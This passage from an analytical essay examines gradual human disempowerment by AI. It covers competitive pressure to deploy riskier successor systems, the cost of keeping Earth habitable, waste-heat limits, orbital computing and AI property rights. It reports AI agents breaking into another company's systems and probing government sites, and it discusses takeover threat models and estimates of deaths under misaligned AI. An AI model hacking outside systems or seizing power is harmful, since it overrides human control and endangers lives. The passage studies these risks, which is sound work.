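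Clifton was less sure that leaders would choose well. They might see their systems outperform people in many other fields and conclude that the systems are better at this too. Competition could make them deploy the systems before testing them properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had begun, leaders might fear that taking back control would put them at a decisive disadvantage. If leaders did judge their systems accurately, he suggested, it might be only because researchers had already done a lot of work on AI cooperation.

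The example works better for a war than for the production web. A war between machines could be over before anyone noticed that the advice was bad. In the production web, farmland and drinking water disappear over years, so an adviser that wrongly predicted they would be safe would have time to see the damage and change its forecast.

Leaders also decide for themselves how much risk to accept, however good the forecast is. Suppose an adviser correctly warns that a gamble has a 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader takes it because a rival is gaining ground. After 35 such gambles, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51 per cent.

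### Riskier successors

Krueger described a similar choice between safety and winning. In his example, an aligned system tells its principals that it can build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, but that they will win if the successor is aligned. They tell it to go ahead. The system has been honest and obedient, yet its principals have accepted a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If they accept the same offer each generation, the chance that every successor is aligned falls below half by the seventh.

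Krueger gave a simple model of the competition behind this, in which there are two teams of people and AI systems, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI for as much power as possible. Those in team B ask for the same, but only if they are certain to stay in charge. He predicted that team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in control.

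Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive. He also argued that if alignment is solved, B's system can pursue power just as A's does, while letting B's people decide how to use that power in the long run. Keeping them alive would take very few resources, so B would barely fall behind.

Greenblatt then considered what would happen if alignment were still unsolved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and the winner takes everything. Without a delay, B wins half the time. If B spends an extra month on safety, it needs a lead of more than a month, so it wins a third of the time. If that month's work has an even chance of producing an aligned system, B wins with people still in charge one time in six.

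Greenblatt regarded this as an ordinary alignment failure made worse by competition, and he treated the month as a one-time delay for B. Krueger seemed to expect such delays to keep recurring. If they added up to three months, even the largest lead in the example would not be enough.

Krueger also thought that good evidence of alignment would remain expensive to obtain, even if the systems were aligned. A careful company would spend the time and money, while a careless one would decide that its system seemed fine and release it. The careless company might well be right about its own system, but if many companies do the same, some will probably be wrong.

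These arguments explain how leaders could knowingly lose an aligned adviser. They lead to human extinction only if the successors that turn out badly can defeat all the others, or if the others fail to act against them. The few great powers Shulman describes could ban the riskiest successors if they trusted each other to obey the ban, but Critch doubted they would reach such an agreement.

### Warnings that leaders ignore

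Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, was torn between the two sides. He thought it natural that people who saw a disaster coming would ask their AI what to do, and that the AI would tell them. But he also suspected that AI that serves people's preferences would not make unwise people wise. Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, and they would all have told him they would be bad for the country. Either he did not ask or he was not persuaded. Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result with AI advisers. People might also prefer systems that flatter them, or stop using one that questions their beliefs.

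Price controls did not threaten Chávez's life, but the leaders in Shulman's scenario learn that they are going to die. That should focus their attention far more, though it matters how soon they expect death to come. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that supports the 2025 paper, quotes an estimate by the researcher known as davidad that an irreversible loss of control could come within one to five years but extinction only after 10 to 20. On that timetable, leaders would have to respond while the danger to their own lives was still a decade or more away, and many of them would have left office before the deaths began.

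Kulveit thought that Greenblatt overestimated how freely leaders can act, because chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they are supposed to direct. He imagined asking an AI system for help. The system tells him that people are gradually losing power and need a massive reform of government, but it declines to say how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching.

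Krueger added that asking for advice takes time. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to consider the result may not survive. Greenblatt replied that people could let aligned systems make the decisions and occasionally ask them whether humans were losing power. Occasional checks seem feasible for catching slow damage to the Earth, since a government needs far fewer meetings to notice that its farmland is disappearing than to supervise every contract.

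*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that restraint would be harder than the sceptics think. If countries cannot agree to stop developing more capable AI, they will find it much harder to agree not to use it, because every firm, person and government that could gain from it would have to refrain. This is a strong objection to any plan for limiting AI throughout the economy, but a government that wants its people to survive could impose narrower limits. It could forbid companies to destroy farmland and let them automate almost everything else. The objection still applies if the companies have become too powerful for the government to enforce even that.

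### What leaders and laboratories did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave a first indication of how companies and governments respond to warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again until it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

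These pauses count against the strongest claims about competition, because both companies gave up training time while they had rivals. But the pauses don't show that a company would hold back for years. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, less than seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

US President Donald Trump was less willing to slow down. In late September, CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. He also signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. His refusal is evidence that a leader can hear warnings from the heads of AI companies and carry on, though it is weaker evidence of what he would do if an adviser he trusted told him that he was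 about to die.

On 25 September the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. This fits Shulman's expectation that a few great powers can bargain with each other, but an incident channel and further talks are far less than the slowdown he thought they could impose.

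## What it would cost to keep the Earth habitable

Shareholders and governments are more likely to protect the Earth if it costs them little. Christiano thinks the cost would be tiny, and he estimated it in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares argued that an AI that did not care about people at all would kill them, both to use the energy in the biosphere as well as the Sun's and to prevent them from building a second AI that might compete with it.

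Christiano replied that Soares should say how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He also guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow its growth by closer to a month than a year.

### What the figures are fractions of

Christiano's fractions are shares of everything the AI could ever obtain, including the matter and energy of billions of galaxies. Delay reduces this total because the expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and that each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, or roughly three galaxies.

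A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. A loss of one part in a billion corresponds to a delay of five years, and one part in a trillion to less than two days, so Christiano's guess of a month fits within his range. The loss would be larger if other civilisations were also settling galaxies. If they started about a billion light years apart and spread at nearly the speed of light, a month's delay would still lose only about one part in four billion.

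Christiano offered no model for the month-long delay and said its length depends a lot on how AI development unfolds. He thought it would be hours or days if progress were as sudden as researchers at MIRI expect. He considered damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and plausible cause of death than an AI that blocks out the Sun.

The same amount of energy can be a tiny fraction of one total and a large fraction of another. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, at about 100 watts per human body. The table compares those 800 gigawatts with Ord's figures for sunlight and humanity's present power use.

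| Power | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's total output |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion human bodies | 1 part in 250,000 | 1 part in 500 trillion |
| Humanity's present power use | 1 part in 17,000 | 1 part in 33 trillion |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | All of it | 1 part in 2 billion |

The first row counts only the energy that bodies use, and farming needs far more sunlight than that, as well as land and water. The last row matters most for the production web. A company that can build throughout the solar system loses almost nothing by leaving the Earth's sunlight alone, while one that can build only on Earth would lose all the sunlight it could use. People don't need all of that sunlight, but Christiano's tiny fractions apply to an industry that can expand into space, and Critch's companies start on Earth.

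Ryan Greenblatt estimated that, for an economy on Earth, feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of world output. With output at around $100 trillion, that is about $125 per person a year, which seems low. But even a cost of 5 per cent would fall to 0.05 per cent once the economy had grown a hundredfold. A defender of the gradual disempowerment thesis, arguing with Greenblatt, thought food was a very low bar and said that living as comfortably as people do today would take something like all of present output. That would be 1 per cent of output after the same growth.

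These percentages assume that food and land keep their present prices. If machines could earn more from a field than a farmer could, keeping it as farmland would cost the income the machines gave up, and that cost could rise with the economy. In Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story, solar panels replace crops for this reason.

### Deaths after an AI takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt used similar reasoning to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI took over the world. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He defined a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions, and excluded cases where they gain that power through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. He guessed that, on average, about half of everyone alive would die in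 such a takeover, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent.

Greenblatt considered three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth destroys what people need to live | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
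| AI kills people in order to take or keep power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The last row applies to cases in which industrial growth has not already killed everyone.

Industrial growth is the cause closest to Critch's ending. Greenblatt expected it to kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to spare them, but he thought a very weak reason would be enough. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and preserving the Earth would probably delay it by less than a year. He estimated that either choice would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. An AI willing to give up that much would keep people alive, though it might leave them in the shelters and boil the oceans.

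Greenblatt thought there was about an 85 per cent chance that AI would have a motive at least this strong. It might care slightly about people, or it might expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that a motive this weak would fail to save people. Multiplying 85 per cent by the remaining 80 per cent gives about a 70 per cent chance that a weak motive exists and is sufficient. The chance of survival is a little higher still because the AI might care much more than this, or might not want to grow quickly.

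The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AI would care even a little. One reader, who found the reasoning sensible, put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the same multiplication gives only a 12 per cent chance that a weak motive saves people. Greenblatt's own estimates had also changed. In the discussion of Soares's essay, he had first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about a third, and later thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent of people would die.

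He gave three reasons why a weak motive might fail. The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wanted. Several AI systems might be competing in a huge industrial race and unable to coordinate to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to such a low priority, as people and organisations often don't.

By Greenblatt's standard, ordinary companies are extremely impatient. If a company discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, delaying all its income by a month reduces its present value by about 0.8 per cent. This is nearly 500 million times the fraction of the reachable universe lost to a month's delay. A loss of 0.8 per cent is still a small price for keeping the owners alive, but large enough for a chief executive to notice.

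Greenblatt's 25 per cent assumes that misaligned AI has already seized power, so it is not an estimate for the production web. In Critch's story nobody seizes power, and at first the companies still have boards and shareholders. The companies don't need to kill people to take over, and have no obvious wish to. Industrial growth is still dangerous, but the motive for preventing the harm is much stronger because the owners themselves want to live. Competition between companies could still stop the owners from acting on that motive, just as it could override a weak motive in Greenblatt's analysis.

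### Can a slight concern for people save them?

Another reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about people might spend none of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. If saving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI has to choose between one planet and about a hundred billion stars, even if it has billions of other galaxies.

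Greenblatt replied that by a slight concern he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large those resources were. He thought this was common in people. Even those who judge actions mainly by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that people often behave this way but doubted that AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, would do so. The human example shows that such a motive is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often training would produce it.

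Yudkowsky made a similar point by comparing sunlight to money. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would give up that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet a stranger can't expect Arnault to send him $77 just because Arnault would hardly miss it.

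Yudkowsky also argued that trade would not protect people. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But this depends on both countries continuing to exist. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work was often worth less than the hay it ate. An AI might likewise gain more by using the Earth's land and sunlight itself than by trading with the people who need them.

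One reader thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong comparison, because people would be asking to keep something they already had. The reader imagined Arnault taking over a company that earns $77 a year, against its founder's wishes, and turning it into one that earns $170 billion a year. The founder then asks for $77 a year to avoid starving. The reader expected Arnault to agree, but accepted that an AI might not.

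If Arnault needed the $77 for his own air, he would pay it, and far more if he had to. Shareholders in the production web are in this position, so an AI system that serves them only has to act on their wish to stay alive, and doesn't need to feel any kindness towards humanity. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, since he says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and that the wish matters far more than the size of the fortune. The objections about slight concern therefore apply mainly to AI that is indifferent to people, and much less to AI that serves living owners.

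They apply again if the companies' systems stop serving their owners, which is how Christiano read Critch's 2021 story. If the systems serve only a few rich owners, those owners might build shelters for themselves and let the rest of the Earth become uninhabitable. This would cost far less than preserving the Earth and could kill billions of people, but humanity would not go extinct if the people in the shelters survived.

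### A small cost for everyone can be a large cost for one company

Owners who want to live may still be unwilling to pay alone to keep the Earth habitable. Suppose a thousand companies pollute the same water supply, each causing 0.1 per cent of the damage. A company that cleans up its waste pays the full cost, but 99.9 per cent of the pollution remains. Its owners gain almost nothing by going first, like the boards deciding whether to keep their check-ins.

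How much a company loses by going first depends on how fast the economy is growing. If two equal companies are doubling in size every year and one stops growing for a month, it will be about 6 per cent smaller than its rival when it starts again. The gap then stays at about 6 per cent as long as both grow at the same rate.

| Time it takes both companies to double in size | Shortfall after a one-month delay | Shortfall after a one-year delay |
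|---|---|---|
| 23 years (about 3% growth a year) | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 year | 6% | 50% |
| 3 months | 21% | 94% |
| 1 month | 50% | 99.98% |

A month's delay would lose each of these companies the same tiny fraction of the galaxies it might eventually reach. But a company that has fallen to half its rival's size may not survive long enough to reach any. The table may overstate the danger at the fastest growth rates, because companies that can double in a month can probably also build cleaner factories sooner. If so, keeping the Earth livable would delay them by less than a month, as Christiano suggested for very sudden progress.

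Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Going a few days faster would hardly increase the total AI systems could obtain, but it could give one of them a much larger share. He was thinking of AI systems at war, where the loser may lose everything. Competition between companies is usually milder, though a small difference in costs can bankrupt a company with thin profits.

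The commenter who thought food was too low a bar gave an example of two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labour. Company A pays one human worker $5,000 and spends the other $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. If every worker produces the same amount, company A's labour costs about 67 per cent more per unit. Investors fund company B, which cuts its prices and drives company A out of business. The commenter thought this could happen even if the AI in both companies was perfectly aligned.

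The example shows how people could lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that companies can't afford to keep them alive. Greenblatt readily accepted that everyone might soon be out of work, but he thought a few people could still keep control and cheaply provide for everyone else. Company A could replace its human worker with five more AI workers, match company B's costs, and support the former employee out of its profits. If only company A paid for such support, it would have less to invest than company B, but as in Christiano's example of owners who save different shares of their income, a small yearly difference would take a long time to matter.

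The commenter's strongest reply was that keeping people alive may eventually cost almost nothing, but could still be expensive when companies are already competing hard using AI workers. A fixed cost that began at 5 per cent of output would still be 0.5 per cent after the economy had grown tenfold. Owners could easily afford that together, but a company with a profit of only 1 per cent of its sales would lose half its profit if it paid 0.5 per cent of sales and its competitors did not.

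A rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of preventing pollution. Suppose companies A and B each have ten AI workers and costs of $10,000 a month, and each would have to spend another $500 a month to keep its waste out of the river. If only company A does so, its costs are 5 per cent higher than company B's. If the law requires both to do it, the river stays clean and neither company falls behind, though customers pay somewhat more or shareholders receive somewhat less.

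The rule only works if it covers all competing companies, including foreign ones. A government could tax goods at the border if they come from foreign companies that can dump their waste freely, but the tax would not protect a river or an atmosphere that both countries share. Breaking the rule also has to cost more than following it. If a company saves $500 a month by cheating and inspectors catch it in one month out of ten, the fine must be more than $5,000. The government also has to be strong enough to collect the fine.

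Inspectors could test the water and photograph the fields to check for damage without looking inside the companies, but they would have to look inside a company to learn whether its board understands its automated chief executive.

Countries face the same problem when they compete. The commenter imagined one nation that spends a lot on supporting its people and another that spends everything on gaining power. If both economies double every year, a month's delay leaves the first nation about 6 per cent smaller than its rival, which it could probably tolerate. If they double every month, the same delay leaves it half its rival's size, and its leaders might refuse to go first even with aligned advisers. A rule covering both nations would remove that disadvantage, and Shulman's few great powers would be in the best position to make one. They would have to give up less growth if heavy industry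 could expand beyond the Earth, which depends on the limits set by waste heat and the cost of launching equipment into space.

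## Whether heavy industry could move off the Earth

Nearly all the sunlight and raw material in the solar system lies beyond the Earth. An automated industry that kept growing would eventually gain far more by building in space than by taking over the last farmland, so it could leave the Earth to people and lose very little. If companies moved there early enough, the extinction in Critch's story would not happen.

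Carl Shulman argues along these lines in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024). He puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, thousands of times as much. Collecting 5 or 10 per cent of that sunlight would provide about a million watts per person. The rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat as the Earth.

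Shulman thinks people in such a rich society could keep the oceans free of solar platforms if they wanted to. They could move computing into space first, because its products are information and don't need to be made near the people who use them.

### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), an analysis of how energy use could make Earth-like planets unlivable, puts human consumption at about 180,000 terawatt-hours a year. That averages about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. People's other effects on the climate, mainly from adding greenhouse gases, have a net warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre. This is nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat is still a very small part of human-caused warming.

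A simple model shows when it would. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount, as an object at about 255 kelvin would. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so an extra q watts per square metre warms the planet by this many degrees:

255 × ((1 + q/240)^(1/4) − 1)

The table applies this formula to energy from nuclear or fossil fuels, all of which adds new heat.

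| Energy use on Earth | Doublings from today | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 °C |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 1 °C |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 39 | 10 °C |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 390 | 70 °C |

The 4 watts in the second row are close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Feedbacks would increase the warming, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect doubled carbon dioxide to eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C, including these feedbacks. That would be harmful but would not kill everyone, though three or four more doublings probably would.

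If energy use grew tenfold every century, the hundredfold rise would take 200 years. Automated industry could make it happen much faster. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note on robots that build more robots, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as production gets cheaper. If it doubled after every three, and energy use grew as fast as the number of robots, the hundredfold rise would take less than five years. Energy use would probably grow more slowly than that at first, because robots are still a small part of industry.

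Davidson and Hadshar also think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Growth by the upper factor would bring it to roughly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and people would be dead long before industry used that much.

### Why solar power adds less heat

A nuclear reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, and fusion would do the same. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and it adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. *Waste Heat and Habitability* puts this extra heat at about 30% of the power produced, at best.

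The extra heat from a solar panel depends on the panel and the surface it covers. Pale desert sand might reflect 35 of every 100 watts of sunlight, while a dark panel reflects five and turns 24 into electricity, so the panel adds 30 watts of heat. A reactor producing the same 24 watts of electricity would add about 72 watts of heat, because it converts only about a third of its heat into electricity. Over dark ocean water, which already absorbs nearly all the light, the panel would add almost no heat.

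Even so, solar power does not remove the limit. Shulman's million watts per person comes to about 8,000 terawatts for eight billion people. Generating that with reactors would add 16 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Solar panels would add nearly 5 in the best case, which is more than a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide adds. An industry that large could probably cancel the warming by reflecting about 2 per cent of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, but somebody would have to pay for the reflectors and maintain them.

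Solar power also needs land. If panels average 50 watts per square metre over day and night, 2,000 terawatts would take 40 million square kilometres, more than twice the area of the world's cropland. Companies could float the panels on the ocean instead. If they chose land because it was cheaper, they would avoid much of the heat problem but cause the farmland loss that starves people in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

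### What it costs to leave

An object must travel at about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth's gravity. The energy needed per kilogram is half the square of that speed, which is about 63 million joules, or 17.4 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost $1.74.

Launching material by rocket costs far more than the energy needed to escape Earth's gravity. Customers of SpaceX's Falcon rockets have paid well over $1,000 per kilogram just to reach low Earth orbit, which takes about half that energy. Most of the price therefore comes from building, maintaining and operating rockets, and companies can reduce it by using each rocket many times.

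Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that SpaceX's launch price per kilogram had dropped by about 20 per cent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. If this continued, the price could fall below $200 by about 2035, though SpaceX would need to launch its new Starship rocket about 180 times a year. With 70 per cent fewer launches, the price might be $300. From Starship's published specifications, they calculated that SpaceX's own costs could fall to $60 per kilogram if it used each component 10 times and to $15 if it used each one 100 times.

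Energy would not hold the move back for long. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that a gigawatt of computing in orbit needs about 10,000 tonnes of satellites, which works out at 100 watts per kilogram. Such a satellite would generate the minimum energy needed to escape the Earth's gravity in about a week. If its rocket used ten times that much energy, the satellite would take about 10 weeks to generate it.

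No one could launch all of heavy industry. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, and launching that much steel at $200 per kilogram would cost $380 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Companies would have to send a small set of mines and factories to the Moon or an asteroid and expand them with local materials. Much of what those factories made could stay in space, because companies in a production web sell mainly to one another.

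### Orbital computing in late 2026

Computing is the first large industry that companies have seriously planned to move off the Earth. A study by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google set out the design for the company's Project Suncatcher, in which clusters of solar-powered satellites would carry Google's AI chips. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a solar panel gets nearly constant sunlight and up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. The satellites would fly a few hundred metres apart so that lasers could carry enough data between them.

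The researchers tested the chips with a proton beam. The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated radiation, but it showed irregularities only after nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission.

Suncatcher's economics depend on the launch price. At $200 per kilogram, launching enough satellites to supply one kilowatt would cost between $810 and $7,500 a year over their lifetimes. US data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year per kilowatt for power. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching even the cheapest satellite design would cost about $6,100 a year per kilowatt, about twice the highest price on the ground. These figures leave out the cost of the satellites themselves, and the researchers say they have not done a full economic analysis. They also say that SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price below which launch might stop being the main obstacle.

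SpaceX's plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission licensed it to launch up to a million computing satellites as part of a project called Starmind. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that each would carry an average of 175 kilowatts of computing equipment. A million of them would use 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power used by the world's data centres in 2025. SpaceX has until 2033 to launch the first satellite and until 2040 to finish, though Musk hopes to start in the third quarter of 2027.

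Very little of this equipment is in orbit yet. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google launched an experimental Suncatcher satellite in October 2026. The start-up Starcloud also has a test satellite in orbit. Mediasat's *SpaceX отримала дозвіл на запуск мільйона супутників для космічних дата-центрів* (2026) reports that Starship's test flights in September and November each carried 26 communications satellites. At Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, Starmind would weigh 1.75 million tonnes and need 17,500 Starship flights if each carried 100 tonnes. SpaceX's new communications satellites last about five years, according to Mediasat. If Starmind's lasted as long, replacing them would take nearly 10 flights a day.

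Cooling is also difficult in orbit, because a computer there can only radiate its heat, while one on the ground can pass it to air or water. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports an estimate of 13,000 square feet of cooling panel per megawatt, or about 210 square metres for each Starmind satellite. Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge develops small computers for satellites, told the same conference that computing in orbit now costs far more than computing on the ground, and that builders could not start with gigawatt data centres. His company would benefit from an industry that starts small, but he has little reason to exaggerate the cost of computing in orbit.

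*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a more favourable estimate of launch costs. If the price reaches $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion, which is modest compared with building a data centre on the ground. But this estimate relies on Musk's figure for the weight of the satellites, and SpaceX has not yet launched any of them.

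Even if SpaceX completes Starmind, its 175 gigawatts will be less than 1 per cent of humanity's current energy use. The satellites will also depend on chips, panels and rockets from factories on Earth. Starmind could show that launch has become cheap and that large computers work in orbit, but a self-sufficient industry would also need mines, smelters and chip factories in space.

### Whether companies would leave in time

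The first factories have to be on Earth, because the existing mines, power stations and robots are here. Factories on Earth could reach the heat limit long before an industry in space grew to a comparable size. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, it would reach 100 times today's level, or 2,000 terawatts, in less than seven years. A space industry that started with Starmind's 175 gigawatts and also doubled every year would take more than 13 years to reach 2,000 terawatts.

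Shipments from Earth would shorten this. By Musk's figure, 2 terawatts of equipment would weigh 20 million tonnes and cost $4 trillion to launch. An economy ten times as large as today's could easily afford that, but the space industry would still need to double about 10 more times to reach 2,000 terawatts. Industry on Earth would therefore have to slow down while industry in space caught up.

The heat limit itself would not make a company slow down, because a factory that uses 1 gigawatt causes only one two-millionth of the warming when total use is 2,000 terawatts, and its owners gain almost nothing by moving it. They will move it when space is cheaper, which depends on what they pay for land, power and permits. Machines can also tolerate more heat than people, so the Earth could become too hot for people while it was still a profitable place for machines. A healthy person with no way to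 cool down dies after several hours in humid air at about 35 °C, while computer chips commonly run at about 70 °C.

Local opposition already gives companies one reason to leave the Earth. Saxena reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in 10 US states backed restrictions on data centres, and that satellite executives said this strengthened the case for computing in orbit. But a company that cannot build in one state can usually move to another state or country much more easily than to space. Shulman also thinks a country such as the United Arab Emirates might welcome the factories if they could make it a hundred times richer, and that its success would encourage other countries to relax their own rules.

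Shulman describes this industry spreading from the first regions to their trading partners, and then to the oceans and space. Most sunlight reaching the Earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, much of it outside any country's territory. A company can also send a solar platform to the Pacific far more cheaply than to the Moon, so the oceans will probably fill up first unless someone protects them.

Cheap access to space could even make countries build faster on Earth. Shulman points out that an industry that doubles 12 times in a year becomes 4,096 times as large. A country with a year's lead could occupy the Moon and the asteroids before its rivals arrived, and might keep that advantage permanently. So each government would want as many factories and launch sites as possible at the start, when restraint on Earth matters most.

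The argument gives much better reason to think that owners could easily spare the Earth than that they would. A company with access to the asteroids loses little by leaving a field alone, but it can mine the asteroids and take the field as well. Whether it does depends on its owners, its AI systems and the law.

### What a limit would have to do

A limit would need to cover the total heat that industry adds, because a thousand efficient factories can add more heat than one wasteful one. Governments could set it at ten times today's energy use, or 200 terawatts. That would allow 25 kilowatts per person instead of 2.5, and add only 0.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface even if all the energy came from reactors. Governments could allow more solar power than nuclear power, as long as they counted the heat from panels absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

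The limit would also have to apply to the oceans, Antarctica and countries that welcome industry, or factories would move there. Farmland and drinking water would need separate protection, because companies could stay within the heat limit and still cover every field with solar panels. Inspectors could check much of this from orbit, since large power stations and solar farms are hard to hide.

Very large industries would have to go beyond low Earth orbit. At about 650 kilometres, the altitude Google plans for its satellites, the Earth fills nearly a third of the sky, so some of the heat from badly oriented radiators would reach the planet.

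Timing may be the hardest part. If energy use doubles every year and governments take three years to agree on a limit of 200 terawatts, they have to start negotiating when use is 25 terawatts, only slightly above today's level. If energy use doubles every month, they need the agreement before the growth begins. Shulman similarly argues that to regulate AI chips, governments would need to set up tracking and enforcement years in advance.

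He is reasonably hopeful that countries would not grow at the maximum possible speed, and suggests that even people who favour rapid growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. But each country would fear that its rivals were growing faster. An agreement to limit industry on Earth would therefore be easier to keep if it also settled how countries would share the Moon and the asteroids, because a government that slowed down on Earth would still get its share.

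## Why AI systems might respect human property

AI systems that cared nothing for people might still leave human property alone, because they would want their own property to be safe. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that people should therefore bring AI systems into existing property law. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He thinks AI systems with lasting goals of their own should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own what a person can own. In the future he describes, AI eventually does all the work, and people live off land and shares but no longer own the AI systems.

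### The fear of being next

Assadi thinks property has two main functions. It lets people coordinate, so nobody has to go door to door each night looking for an empty house. It also rewards effort, since a restaurant owner may not bother to clean the floors if she expects to lose the restaurant tomorrow.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because every other American would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property work and invest less, which leaves less for everyone to buy. American households own more than $160 trillion, so taking Alaska would make the others at most about 0.6 per cent richer, and they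 would end up poorer if the loss of confidence cut the value of everything else by 1 per cent.

Assadi expects AI systems to reason the same way, as long as they differ in ability. He imagines three grades of system, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. People are weaker than all three. If the B and C systems took everything people owned, the A systems would see that they were now the weakest owners.

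A simple calculation shows how little fear this takes. Suppose people own a fraction h of all property, and the AI systems divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. If the seizure creates a probability p that an AI system later loses everything, its expected wealth is multiplied by:

(1 − p) / (1 − h)

The AI system loses on average whenever p is greater than h. The added risk has to exceed 10 per cent if people own 10 per cent of all property, but only 1 per cent if they own 1 per cent. People could therefore become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrinks, provided AI systems still think that what happens to people could happen to them.

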